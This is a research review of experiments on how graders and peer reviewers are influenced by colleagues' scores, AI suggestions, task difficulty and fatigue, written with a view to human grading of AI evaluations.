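For one document in each language pair, Riley and colleagues added marks for serious errors where none of the three translators had found any error. Reviewers left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in the Chinese–English document and 24.8% in the English–German one. The researchers had expected almost none to remain. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. The median reviewer kept 8.8% for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German.

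The researchers had no answer key, so they judged accuracy by how well people agreed when they had not seen each other's marks. If Ana reviews her own marks while Ben and Carl swap theirs, she can't copy from either of them. If Ana and Ben then agree more than they did before reviewing, both have probably become more accurate. In one such comparison, agreement about which parts of a translation were wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German.

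Seeing a colleague's marks seems to have helped more than a second look alone. In three of four comparisons, a translator's marks became more similar to an outsider's after the translator reviewed a colleague's marks than after a review of their own. The differences are small, though, and longer lists of errors overlap more by chance. Agreement about which of two translations was better also rose, which is harder to explain as chance overlap. But greater agreement could come from mistakes that translators tend to share, so measuring agreement is a weaker test than checking marks against a trusted answer key.

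The translators all marked the documents before seeing a colleague's version, so the data also include each translator's private judgements. Researchers could use these judgements to estimate the influence weight for expert graders directly.

### What an answer key would have to show

People in Schroeder and colleagues' study may have accepted GPT-4's labels because the labels were good. The control group's majority labels are not reliable enough to rule this out. In a pilot, agreement among annotators working alone was only low or medium, depending on the label. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed more with each other (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the control group. The models may have identified the themes more accurately than tired crowd workers, or both models may have made the same mistakes.

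Showing that suggestions help annotators would require an answer key from people who had never seen the suggestions, and assisted annotators would have to be more accurate against that key than unassisted annotators on the same items. Even then, an average improvement could hide new mistakes on items where the suggestion was wrong. Suppose that seeing an autograder's verdict raises accuracy by 15 percentage points when the verdict is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong. Average accuracy then rises by 11.5 points if the autograder is right 90% of the time, but by only one point if it is right 60% of the time. In both cases, graders become worse at catching the autograder's mistakes, which may be their main job.

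In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", although the researchers had chosen the figures and made some of them wrong. Workers caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. The study had a suitable answer key but no unassisted group. Workers might have missed many of the same errors without any suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how much the suggestions contributed.

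Beck and colleagues randomised other parts of the task, so they can say what made people rely on the suggestions more or less. It made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which is surprising if people learn quickly how far to trust an AI. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help either, but it was only £0.75. When workers had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through, but this is a correlation, so something else about them could explain it.

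In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowd workers to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The study had both an unassisted group and an answer key, which came from more careful human raters. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%, so the workers would have done better on average by copying it.

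The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated these and some easier sentences. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how accurate three of the groups were when the fact-checker's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

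| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than that of people working alone. Showing a confidence figure beside the verdict also led people to accept wrong verdicts. Showing the verdict alone, the closest equivalent to seeing a score, improved accuracy when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was lower than in the unassisted group, but not significantly. Showing two opposing AI arguments had no clear effect. Only the group that saw search results and evidence was significantly more accurate overall than the unassisted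 group.

By the standard above, evidence without a verdict improved the ratings on these sentences and did no measurable harm. The reasoning and verdict failed that standard because they made people worse at catching the AI's errors. The 280 sentences are close to a worst case, though. Following the fact-checker's verdict would have done much less damage on sentences where it was confident and nearly always right.

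The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round with the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 hard sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and workers who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence figure were less accurate than those who worked alone. These practised workers made fewer errors of their own, so they should have relied on the AI less than beginners did, but they evidently still relied on it too much.

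## What happens when expert reviewers see each other's scores

Scientists who review grant proposals and conference papers often see each other's scores, unlike the translators who reviewed a colleague's error marks. Reviewing is similar to grading long AI answers because reviewers read complex writing in their own field, score it against written criteria, often disagree, and have no answer key to check who was right. They usually score alone before discussing their reviews, so researchers have been able to run experiments inside real competitions.

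### Invented scores in a real competition

For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues added a stage to a competition they ran with Harvard Medical School in 2017. Applicants wrote up to three pages about a health problem that computing might help to solve. The 47 proposals competed for twelve prizes of $500 or $1,000. The organisers recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools, matched them to proposals by expertise and assigned about nine to each proposal. Most reviewers read only one proposal.

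Reviewers rated a proposal's clarity, data quality, feasibility, impact and innovation, then gave it an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The next screen showed their own scores beside a range, such as "2–5", that the researchers had invented but presented as other reviewers' scores. The range lay entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's overall score, and its midpoint was 2.75 points away on average. For reviewers who had given a score from 3 to 6, the researchers randomly chose whether to show a higher or lower range. Reviewers who had given a 1 or 2 always saw a higher range, and those who had given a 7 or 8 always saw a lower one.

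The reviewers could then change their scores. They did not know who the applicants or the other reviewers were, and no colleague would learn whether they had changed a score, so they had little social reason to conform. To protect the applicants, the organisers used only the first scores to award the prizes, but the reviewers did not know this.

Reviewers changed their overall score in 47.1% of the 393 reviews in which they saw invented scores. All but one of these changes were towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. Eighteen were by two points and one was by three. In another 30 reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed anything.

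Including unchanged reviews, scores moved by about half a point on average. Dividing this by the average distance of 2.75 points gives an influence weight of just under 0.2. But few reviewers moved a fifth of the distance. More than half did not change their scores, and the rest moved about 40% of the way. Reviewers could give only whole numbers, so some who kept their scores may have wanted to change them slightly.

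Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that the reviewers gave other people's opinions too little weight, as participants in laboratory studies usually do. The reviewers were shown a range of scores, which implied at least two other people. If there were two, both as skilled as the reviewer and judging independently, the best weight on their average score would be two-thirds. The scores were invented, but the reviewers could not know that.

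For scores in the middle of the scale, the invented range carried no information about the proposal, so following it could only add noise. For extreme scores, following it may well have brought reviewers closer to the real consensus. A reviewer who had given an 8, for example, always saw lower scores, and the other reviewers' real scores were probably lower too. The study had no outside measure of the proposals' quality, so it can't show whether the revised scores were better or worse overall.

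Descriptions of this experiment give the number of participants as either 277 or 247, depending on whether they count the control group. An earlier draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, lists 30 control reviews by 30 different people, which leaves 247 who saw invented scores.

The draft describes assigning every review to a condition independently, yet all 30 control reviewers did only one review each. People who did only one review wrote slightly less than half of all the reviews, so chance would almost never produce a control group made up entirely of them. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways. The control group was also so small that 30 unchanged reviews would not be very surprising even if reviewers changed 10% of scores without any prompting. Still, 10% is so far below 47% that the invented scores must have caused most of the changes.

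### Who changed their scores

Women changed their scores more often than men, by 12.5 percentage points after adjusting for academic rank, citations, expertise, confidence and the first score. The gap was wider when fewer of a proposal's reviewers were women, and it disappeared when about 60% of them were.

The most cited reviewers changed their scores least often. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured status by the *h-index*, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Reviewers in the top tenth, with an h-index above 68, changed their scores 24 percentage points less often than the others.

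Men and women reported similar confidence, and their first scores were about equally far from the average of the other reviewers' real scores, so lower accuracy does not seem to explain why women changed their scores more often. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers used stereotypes to guess how they compared with colleagues they couldn't see. They did not measure those guesses, so this remains speculation. The comparisons also rest on fewer than 90 women and fewer than 30 highly cited reviewers, and the researchers could not assign gender or fame at random.

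If the pattern is real, it changes how much each reviewer's opinion counts. Suppose a famous professor gives an answer a 3, a junior colleague gives it a 7, and each then sees the other's score. If only the junior colleague moves, to a 6, the average falls from 5 to 4.5. The professor has gained influence by being harder to persuade, whether or not the 3 was more accurate. A team that adds a junior grader for a different point of view may lose much of it once the scores are visible.

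The stated source of the scores made little difference. The screen attributed them either to scientists with research interests like the reviewer's or to data scientists. Reviewers changed 48.1% of their scores when the others were attributed to their own discipline and 46.1% when they were attributed to another. Reviewers may not have noticed the label, or they may have thought both kinds of expertise were useful for proposals that combined medicine and computing. The label also didn't identify anyone as more senior or more accurate.

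### Are low scores more persuasive than high ones?

Reviewers who had given a score from 3 to 6 changed it about half the time, whether the invented scores were higher or lower. Reviewers lowered 64% of the very high scores but raised only 24% of the very low ones. Seeing lower scores may make a reviewer who found no flaw in a proposal suspect that they missed one, but seeing higher scores gives a reviewer little reason to disregard a fatal flaw they found.

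But people who give very low scores may be more stubborn than people who give very high ones. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, therefore ran a second experiment in a competition with more money at stake, which offered five awards of up to $50,000 for research on microbes in the human body. The organisers assigned 92 reviewers to 50 proposals, for 338 reviews in total, each scored from 1 to 9. This time reviewers saw a range of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 whatever score they had given, so the range sometimes included their own score. Most did several reviews, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to higher and lower scores.

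Lane and colleagues combined the results with those from the first competition. The table shows how many points reviewers changed their scores by, compared with reviewers who saw a range that included their own score.

| Reviews compared | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| First scores in the middle of the scale | −0.63 | +0.56 |
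| The same, allowing for the exact first score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| The same, also allowing for differences between reviewers | −0.91 | +0.51 |

Lower scores had more influence than higher ones in every row, but the first row exaggerates the difference because it includes the extreme scores, for which the direction was not random. For scores in the middle, the simplest comparison shows a gap of only 0.06 points, which could easily be due to chance. The last row shows a much larger gap, but it uses only 305 reviews, and each of its figures is uncertain by about 0.16 points. Lane and colleagues found the same tendency when they analysed each competition separately. The tendency is probably real, but much of its size depends on the extreme scores.

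In the second competition, reviewers also explained why they had or hadn't changed a score. When they had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments were about the proposal itself, such as its methods or likely impact, compared with 74% when they had seen higher scores and 62% when the range included their own score. In many of the other comments, reviewers said only that they were confident or that the scores agreed. One reviewer who had given a 5 saw a range of 1–3 and lowered the score to 3, noting that the applicants had not explained how they would deal with a factor that could distort their results.

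Lane and colleagues conclude that seeing low scores made reviewers look harder for weaknesses. This fits Strack and Mussweiler's theory that people look for evidence that matches the number they have seen. But the comment box was on the same page as the revised score and asked for reasons, so a reviewer who had moved toward the others' scores could have looked for a flaw afterwards to justify the change. The researchers did not check whether the flaws were real, which matters because finding a real flaw improves a review even if an invented score prompted the search.

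In 160 reviews, the invented range happened to contain the average score that other reviewers had really given. These reviews come closest to showing what would happen if reviewers saw real scores. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. Scores of the same proposal also moved closer together, with their average standard deviation falling from 2.18 to 1.92 in the first competition and from 1.14 to 0.95 in the second.

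Small changes in scores changed the winners. When Lane and colleagues ranked the proposals using only these 160 reviews, four of the top ten in the first competition dropped out after the revisions, as did two of the top five in the second. With so few reviews per proposal, many averages were close, and one point could move a proposal several places. The same would happen on a leaderboard of AI systems whose average scores are nearly equal. Neither competition had a trusted ranking for comparison, so the turnover doesn't show that the new winners were worse.

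### Does it matter who speaks first?

Reviewers at a machine learning conference submit their reviews, read the authors' reply and then discuss the paper online, exchanging arguments as well as scores. If the first person to speak has too much influence, whether a paper is accepted could depend on who happens to open the discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for this effect at ICML 2020, one of the field's largest conferences.

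The researchers chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers. For a random 755 of these, they asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion and later asked the reviewer with the lowest score to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. If they had asked only the first reviewer in each discussion, the two groups would have differed in who took part as well as in who spoke first. Neither the reviewers nor the people who supervised the discussions knew about the experiment.

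Not everyone complied, but the requests considerably changed who went first. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. On a scale from 1 to 6, the openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

If openers had swayed the other reviewers, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% from the group whose discussions critics had usually opened. This difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts and could be due to chance. Plausible values for it range from 8 percentage points in the critics' favour to 1 point in the enthusiasts' favour. The requests put the enthusiast first in only an extra 44% of discussions, so the effect on those discussions could be somewhat larger. Even so, the data would be hard to reconcile with an advantage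 of more than two or three points for having an enthusiast speak first.

The reviewers still changed their scores. Openers lowered theirs by an average of 0.10 points in the first group and raised them by an average of 0.20 in the second. Other reviewers' changes balanced these out, so the average score of all reviewers hardly changed in either group. Reviewers moved towards the middle no matter who started, and the standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups.

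Everyone in the trial could read the other reviews, so the trial can't show how much of this movement came from seeing other reviewers' scores. Some of it may have come from the authors' reply or from arguments in the discussion. Measuring the effect of seeing scores would require a group of papers whose reviewers never saw one another's. Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence that the reviewer who opens the discussion has special influence, which is a narrower result than finding that reviewers don't influence one another.

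Earlier experiments had suggested that the first speaker does matter. In some of them, however, the first speaker volunteered, and volunteers may also be more forceful or better informed. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Weisband in which randomly chosen first speakers had much less influence than volunteers, but the groups knew that the choice was random and may have taken the speaker less seriously. The ICML reviewers did not know that their first speaker had been chosen at random, so their discussions were more like normal ones. They had also written full reviews before anyone spoke, so the opening comment was rarely the first opinion they had formed or read.

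### Closer scores after a discussion

Reviewers usually agree more after they have talked. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites three studies of grant panels in which disagreement fell sharply after discussion. But Fogelholm and colleagues, who wrote one of the three, say in its title that panel discussion "does not improve reliability".

Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study in which Hofer and colleagues (2000) had pairs of reviewers judge the quality of medical care and discuss their judgements. Agreement rose within each pair but not between reviewers from different pairs. If discussion had helped each pair find the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too. More likely, each pair settled on its own compromise.

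Comparing the scores of groups that held separate discussions is a useful test for AI evaluations because it needs no answer key. In the Rwandan evaluation of medical advice, the doctors in each of two groups discussed their scores until they were within a point of each other, but the two groups scored different questions. If they had scored some of the same questions, the researchers could have checked whether the discussions brought the two groups closer together or only the doctors within each group. Even then, two groups can agree because they share a mistaken belief, and a discussion that corrects a rare slip will barely change the agreement between groups.

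Records of real conferences also show reviewers moving towards each other's scores. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Gao and colleagues of the ACL 2018 language technology conference, in which a reviewer's final score depended mostly on their first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. The authors' reply to the reviews had only a marginal effect. The reflection problem applies here too, because nobody had randomised what the reviewers saw.

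### A reviewer's own first score

Asking for a private score first may create another anchor. A reviewer who has written down a 5 may stay too close to it when better information arrives from a colleague or the authors. Liu and colleagues tested this with 108 computer science researchers, nearly all doctoral students, who each reviewed the same invented paper in a half-hour video call.

The paper described software for spotting untrustworthy products in online shops, and an animated chart showed its main result. For half of the participants, the animation was stuck on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement over the existing method. After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover the fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores. If first scores act as anchors, the revised scores should have stayed below those of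 the other half, who saw the working animation from the start.

Blaming the website for the broken chart was clever because it gave reviewers no good reason to hold the fault against the authors. When real authors correct a mistake of their own, reviewers may still mark them down for having made it.

| Score | Before the correction | After the correction | Those who saw the right chart from the start |
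|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The average score for evidence rose to match the other group's. The overall score rose three-quarters of the way, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues therefore found no significant evidence of anchoring.

The overall score was unlikely to reveal any anchoring, though. The broken chart lowered it by only about half a point, so anchoring could have produced a difference of half a point at most. Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the researchers would have needed more than 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but they had 54. They acknowledge that scores varied more than they had expected when they planned the study. The evidence score is more informative because the chart affected it more, but the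 data still can't rule out moderate anchoring.

The trial also shows why counting changed scores is a poor way to detect anchoring. Only 15 of the 54 people who saw the correction changed their overall score, but the group's average ended up close to that of people who had no earlier score to stick to. Most of the 54 probably thought the better result didn't deserve a higher overall score. Several participants said they couldn't tell whether either result was impressive, because the paper included nothing to compare it with.

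The few participants who lacked confidence may have behaved differently. The revised overall scores of the 13 least confident people in one group averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for the 13 least confident people who saw the right chart from the start. The more confident participants averaged 6.00 in both groups. These subgroups are so small that the difference is little more than a reason for another study.

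### Three different kinds of influence

Reviewers changed almost half of their scores in one experiment, while two other experiments found no clear effect. These results don't conflict, because the experiments varied different factors.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What every group had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Whether reviewers saw other scores | A private score and a chance to revise it | Reviewers changed 47% of scores after seeing others and none otherwise |
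| Stelmakh and colleagues | Who opened the discussion | All the reviews and scores | No clear difference in acceptance |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether reviewers gave a score before seeing the right chart | The right chart by the end | No clear difference in final scores |

Seeing each other's scores could influence all the graders before a discussion begins, even if, as at ICML, it makes no difference who speaks first. A grader who revises freely after a factual correction may also be influenced by a colleague's score. In Liu and colleagues' trial, the new information was a better chart, which participants could judge for themselves, while Teplitskiy and colleagues' reviewers saw only scores, without reasons.

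The trials also measured different outcomes. Teplitskiy and colleagues counted changes to individual scores, while the main outcome at ICML was whether the conference accepted a paper. Two reviewers can move their scores much closer together without changing the average or the decision.

### From research proposals to AI answers

The most relevant finding for AI grading is that expertise doesn't protect reviewers from peer influence. Medical faculty with years of experience privately changed their scores after seeing only the range of strangers' scores. There is no obvious reason why doctors or biologists grading a chatbot's answers would behave differently when they see a colleague's score in a spreadsheet.

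The size of the effect is harder to predict for graders of AI evaluations. If they behaved like the medical faculty, with an influence weight of 0.2, the average in the two-grader model would stay almost as accurate, but the correlation between the graders' scores would rise from 0.50 to 0.65.

A weight of 0.2 may be too low for projects in which graders see a colleague's score before giving their own, because the reviewers had already committed to a private score. On the other hand, the invented range seemed to come from several people who all disagreed with the reviewer. A single colleague's score should have less influence, and it will usually be closer to the grader's own.

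The workloads also differ. Most reviewers in the first competition read one short proposal, while each evaluator in Rwanda gave more than 17,000 scores. A grader who sees the same colleague's scores hundreds of times can learn, as no reviewer in these experiments could, whether that colleague is strict, careless or usually right, and may then follow those scores more or less.

Nobody can be sure how good a grant proposal is until someone has done the research. Many AI answers, however, contain claims that a grader can check, such as a drug dose or a step in a proof. Other people's scores should have less influence on such items, provided that graders take the trouble to check. When judging whether an answer is suitably cautious, a grader is in much the same position as a grant reviewer.

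The stronger influence of critical scores needs the most care in safety evaluations, because some safety rubrics give high scores to dangerous answers. Grant reviewers who see critical scores seem to look harder for faults. On a rubric for the quality of medical advice, a low score is the critical one, so visible scores might make graders harsher on average. On a rubric that rates danger, a high score is the critical one, and it may prompt a second grader to look for a danger they had missed. If graders respond to criticism in general, visible scores would push quality ratings down and danger ratings up. If they respond to low numbers as such, both ratings would go down, and a team would underestimate the danger. The grant experiments can't show which of these happens, because low scores were the critical ones in both competitions.

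## How task difficulty and workload change the influence

The medical faculty's influence weight of about 0.2 may poorly predict how graders respond to a colleague's score when they have hundreds of long AI answers to grade on subjects they only partly understand.

### Hard items and busy graders

*Difficulty* is how hard an item is to score correctly without time pressure. An item can be difficult because the answer is long, judging it takes specialist knowledge, or the rubric is vague. *Workload* is how much a grader has to do in the time available. It depends on the number of items in a session, the time allowed for each, and any other tasks that divide the grader's attention.

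Difficulty and workload are easy to confuse because hard items take longer to grade. Suppose a grader has to score six items an hour, with ten minutes for each. If an easy item takes her four minutes and a hard one takes fifteen, she will run out of time only on the hard ones. If she follows a colleague's score more closely on those items, the reason could be that she can't judge them or that she didn't finish reading them.

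### The best weight on a hard item

A grader's best influence weight is her own error variance divided by the sum of hers and her colleague's. It therefore depends on whether an item is harder for her than for her colleague.

| Item | Her error variance | Colleague's error variance | Best weight on the colleague's score | Her error variance at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
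| Hard only for her | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard for both | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Hard only for the colleague | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Specialist knowledge can produce the pattern in any of these rows. A general practitioner who grades a chatbot's advice on a rare blood disorder should give a haematologist's score a lot of weight, but has no reason to give another general practitioner's score more weight than usual.

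Length usually makes an item harder for everyone. The TREC assessors, for example, sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Two people who read the same long answer are about equally likely to miss something, so the best weight for a colleague's score stays near 0.5. But the colleague's score helps more, because when both error variances rise from 1 to 4, moving halfway toward it removes 2 units of variance instead of 0.5. A grader therefore has good reason to ask for a colleague's score more often on long answers, but not to give it more weight.

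When criteria are vague, two graders may disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the rubric's only criterion is that a reply be "suitably cautious". If the team wants the average opinion of its graders, the formula still applies, with each grader's distance from that average replacing error. If the team wants to know how widely opinions differ, the best weight is zero.

Even if w never changes, influence will look stronger on hard items. When both error variances rise from 1 to 4, the typical gap between two private scores doubles, from about 1.4 points to 2.8. A grader who always moves a fifth of the way toward the other score moves about 0.3 points on an easy item and 0.6 on a hard one. On a whole-number scale, she will also change her score more often when items are hard. A team that counts score changes or measures their size could wrongly conclude that its graders rely more on each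 other on hard items.

Influence can also hide which items are hard. In the two-grader model, raising both error variances to 4 lowers the correlation between independent graders from 0.50 to 0.20. If the second grader moves halfway towards the first one's score, the correlation on these hard items becomes 0.77. The hard items would then appear easier to judge than easy items graded independently.

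### What people do with advice on hard tasks

*Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (Gino and Moore, 2006; journal publication 2007) reports two experiments on whether people adjust their use of advice to the difficulty of a task. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, one experiment had 61 participants, mostly university students, and the advice came from other participants who were generally no better informed. The best weight to give the advice was therefore about 0.5 on every task. Gino and Moore reported that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they received it automatically or had to ask for it.

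This study's results may not be sound, though it would otherwise be the obvious one to rely on. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data for their joint work. In 2024 Moore wrote on its page about the paper that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data, and that he had never had access to the raw data. He also linked to a replication that failed to confirm the results and said he was unsure whether the paper's claims were true. The finding should carry little weight, even though it fits common sense, which may be why people still cite it.

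*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets from experiments in which a total of 17,296 people could revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. On average, they moved 39% of the way towards the advice. When the description of the adviser gave no hint of how good the advice was, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of doctors or forecasts of coffee sales.

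Scoring an answer against a vague rubric is more like rating a doctor than estimating a distance. If graders behaved like the people in these studies, two graders would be equivalent to 1.78 independent graders on items with a definite answer and 1.54 on vaguer items. However, the meta-analysis mostly compares different studies, which varied in much more than the type of question. Its 53 articles also include the 2007 paper and at least four others by Gino.

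The usual way of calculating the weight of advice may also exaggerate the effect of difficulty. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers typically record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice, which inflates the average much as discarding negative weights does. Suppose people ignore a number 4 points away from their own score, but on reflection revise that score by −1, 0 or 1 point equally often on an easy task and by −2, 0 or 2 on a hard one. The average weight is then 0.08 on the easy task and 0.17 on the hard one, so difficulty appears to double the number's influence even though people ignored it on both tasks.

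People may take more advice on hard or vague questions because they are less sure of their own answers. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) argue that people neglect advice because they are confident in their first estimate and have little trust in the adviser. When they made a visual task harder by blurring what people had to judge, people took more advice. Blurring makes the task harder without changing the question, so it is better evidence than a comparison between different questions, such as coffee sales and city distances. But a grader who loses confidence because an item is hard, and forgets that it is just as hard for her colleague, will give the colleague's score too much weight.

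People take the difference in skill into account to some extent. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people low, medium or high training on a task and then showed them advice. Everyone took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, and they took more as the difference in experience grew. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Taking some advice from a novice can also be right, since by the formula the best weight on any independent, unbiased score is above zero.

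A grader can compare herself with a colleague only if she knows something about them, so she can't tell from an unlabelled score in a spreadsheet whether an item was hard only for her or for both of them. In the meta-analysis, people moved 48% of the way towards advice from sources that sounded good, 37% for neutral sources and 32% for sources that sounded poor. The accuracy of the advice did not independently predict how far people moved.

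### Does caring more about accuracy help?

Telling graders how much difficult items matter may make them more susceptible to influence on those items. In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) updated Asch's method and varied both the difficulty of the task and the incentive to be accurate. On the easy task, people followed others' wrong answers less when accuracy mattered more. On the difficult task, they followed them more, and a second experiment with a difficult task had the same result.

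Both results make sense if people were using the others' answers as information, as the trivia players described by Franzen and Mader seem to have done. When a mistake would have serious consequences, people have good reason to trust their own eyes if they can see the answer, and will look for help if they can't.

In a safety evaluation, the items that matter most are often the hardest, such as a long answer about a dangerous pathogen. Reminding graders of the stakes could make them check easy items more carefully but defer to a colleague on hard ones. But Baron and colleagues paid people to give a quick judgement, not to study a document. A grader who has time to look things up can respond to higher stakes by doing more research, which makes her private score more accurate and gives her less reason to defer.

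### Why a busy grader might copy

The explanations of anchoring lead to different predictions about workload. If a grader starts at a score she has seen and adjusts until she runs out of effort, a busy grader will stop sooner and end up closer to that score. If she looks for evidence that fits the score, the effect of workload is less clear, because a hurried grader has less time to find evidence of any kind. If she treats the score as information, she should follow it more when she knows she has read the answer badly.

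A grader who makes larger errors because she is short of time should give a colleague's visible score more weight, provided the colleague was not also rushed. If her error variance rises from 1 to 4 because she has ten minutes instead of thirty, she is in the same position as a grader who lacks specialist knowledge. The best weight for her to give the colleague's score is 0.8 if the colleague had plenty of time and 0.5 if both had the same quota, but she can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

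A busy grader may also copy some of the first grader's scores without reading the answers, which is harder to defend. If she copies a share *c* of the scores and gives the others her usual weight *w*, her average weight on the first grader's scores is *c* + (1 − *c*)*w*. With *w* at 0.2, copying one score in ten raises the average to 0.28. One item in ten then has no second reader, even though the average looks harmless.

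In the example of two graders who each miss 20% of dangerous outputs, 40 out of 1,000 get past both if they grade independently, and 56 do if the second copies a tenth of the first one's decisions. Suppose that hurrying raises each grader's own miss rate to 30%. Then 90 get past both independent graders, and the same amount of copying raises that to 111. With these numbers, hurrying adds more misses than the copying it encourages. A team that hid the scores to prevent copying but kept the quota would still miss 90, more than twice the 40 that independent graders with enough time would miss.

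### Tired judges at a search engine

Microsoft employs many people, called judges, to label how good a web page is for a given Bing search. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand of these labels to see how scores change with time and tiredness. The judges chose from five labels, from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a 0–100 scale. The judges had trained on tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and they were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

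The judges' average scores still varied by time of day, from 3.79 points below the overall mean in the small hours to 2.71 above it during the day. The pattern remained when Thomas and colleagues controlled for differences between judges, so it wasn't only because stricter people worked at night. The versions of its search engine that Bing compares usually differ by a few points at most, so a new version could seem better than an old one because judges scored the new one during the day and the old one at night.

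Scores also rose by 1.09 points for each hour that a judge worked without a long break. This effect is small. Neighbouring labels are 25 points apart, so after four hours the average would have risen by about a sixth of that gap. Over the same period, judges spent less time on each page and their successive scores became more alike. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges were probably assuming that a page was adequate instead of checking it. Judges could also have become more fluent, but that alone would not make their scores rise and become more alike.

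Scores rose over long sessions during the day and fell over long sessions at night, so tiredness didn't always make judges more generous. A judge's usual strictness affected scores far more than session length did. Judges at the lower and upper quartiles of strictness were 13 points apart on the 100-point scale.

Doing several types of task was associated with slightly worse work. In a separate set of more than 300 million small tasks, over half of the workers did more than one type of task within twelve minutes. Each additional type in a day was associated with a 0.3% drop in agreement with known correct answers and a 0.06% drop in agreement with other workers. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that switching caused the drop. Careless people may switch more, and people doing badly at one task may leave it for another.

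These results describe the scores themselves, not how strongly a colleague's score influences a judge. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the order of items might matter more when a judge is already tired, but they did not test this. They also describe a smaller experiment by Eickhoff in which search judges followed other people's labels, even when the researcher had invented them. That experiment did not vary how tired or busy the judges were.

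Fatigue can nevertheless look like influence. If a team shows graders their colleagues' scores only in the afternoon, and most of those scores are high, graders who give higher scores as they tire will seem to be following their colleagues. Tired graders who all settle on the same comfortable score will also agree more, even if they haven't seen each other's work. A study of influence therefore needs a control group at each level of workload, made up of graders who are shown no scores.

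### Carry-over from one item to the next

In a long session, graders' own earlier scores can also influence later ones, which is anchoring but not peer influence. Thomas and colleagues compared the first label in each session with the ones that followed, using over 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges. If the first label was "bad", later ones were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". If the first was "perfect", later ones were 47% more likely to be "perfect". The second label matched the first most often, and after about ten labels, matches were no more common than expected by chance.

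The pages came in random order, so a run of good pages is unlikely to explain the pattern. A judge's strictness could also drift during a session, which would make neighbouring labels more alike than distant ones even if no label influenced the next. The average drift of 0.013 points per label is far too slow to explain the pattern, but individual judges may have drifted faster, in either direction.

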